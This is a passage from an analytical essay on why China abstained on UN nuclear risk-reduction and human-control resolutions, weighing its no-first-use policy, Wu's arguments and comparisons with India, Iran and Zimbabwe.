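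Wu's article also argues for change. He thinks China should come to see risk reduction as a shared interest and that dialogue among experts helps, but he doubts Chinese strategists will accept this until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He asks Washington to show restraint in missile defence and offensive weapons. Xi, Putin and Trump announced a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026, and it began without much sign of such restraint. This suggests that China can at least start talking before its conditions are met.

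*China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) likewise disputes the claim that China is "just not interested" in arms control. According to the paper, the United States and China made some progress during the Obama years, but differences between their approaches prevented a breakthrough. This progress suggests that China's reluctance is not fixed. What was offered and which government offered it seem to have mattered, even if neither was decisive.

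### No-first-use as a reason for silence

China's emphasis on no-first-use explains its priorities well, including the 25 elements it proposed for the 2026 NPT document, which began with disarmament and left out AI. China also regards its record as a contribution in itself. The white paper, in the text carried by China Daily, describes China's nuclear policy as the "most stable, consistent and predictable" among the nuclear-weapon states. Officials who believe this would naturally think other governments have more to promise.

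China's worry that small steps will replace disarmament is a weaker explanation for abstaining on Mexico's resolution. Iran and Zimbabwe share that worry, but both voted for the resolution and told the First Committee that risk reduction was no substitute for eliminating nuclear weapons. China could have voted yes, stated the same reservation, and added a sentence on no-first-use.

This account can be defended for Seoul, but not for resolution 80/23. The United States was behind the Seoul text and could have used the result to look responsible, since everyone sees the result and few people read explanations of vote. But it voted against resolution 80/23, so it could hardly have claimed credit for it.

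India, which also has a no-first-use policy, abstained on Mexico's draft. Its delegate mentioned the policy when explaining a vote on another nuclear resolution, but not when explaining this abstention. No-first-use therefore does not seem to have been the obstacle, at least for India.

China also did not explain why it withheld support from the texts on human control. If its no-first-use policy had been the reason, that would have been easy and respectable to say. Its silence fits slightly better with a reason that is awkward to state, such as secrecy about command procedures, or with a lack of interest. This is weak evidence, because governments often give no explanation. India and Japan explained their abstentions on Mexico's draft on 3 November, but most of the 44 governments that abstained did not.
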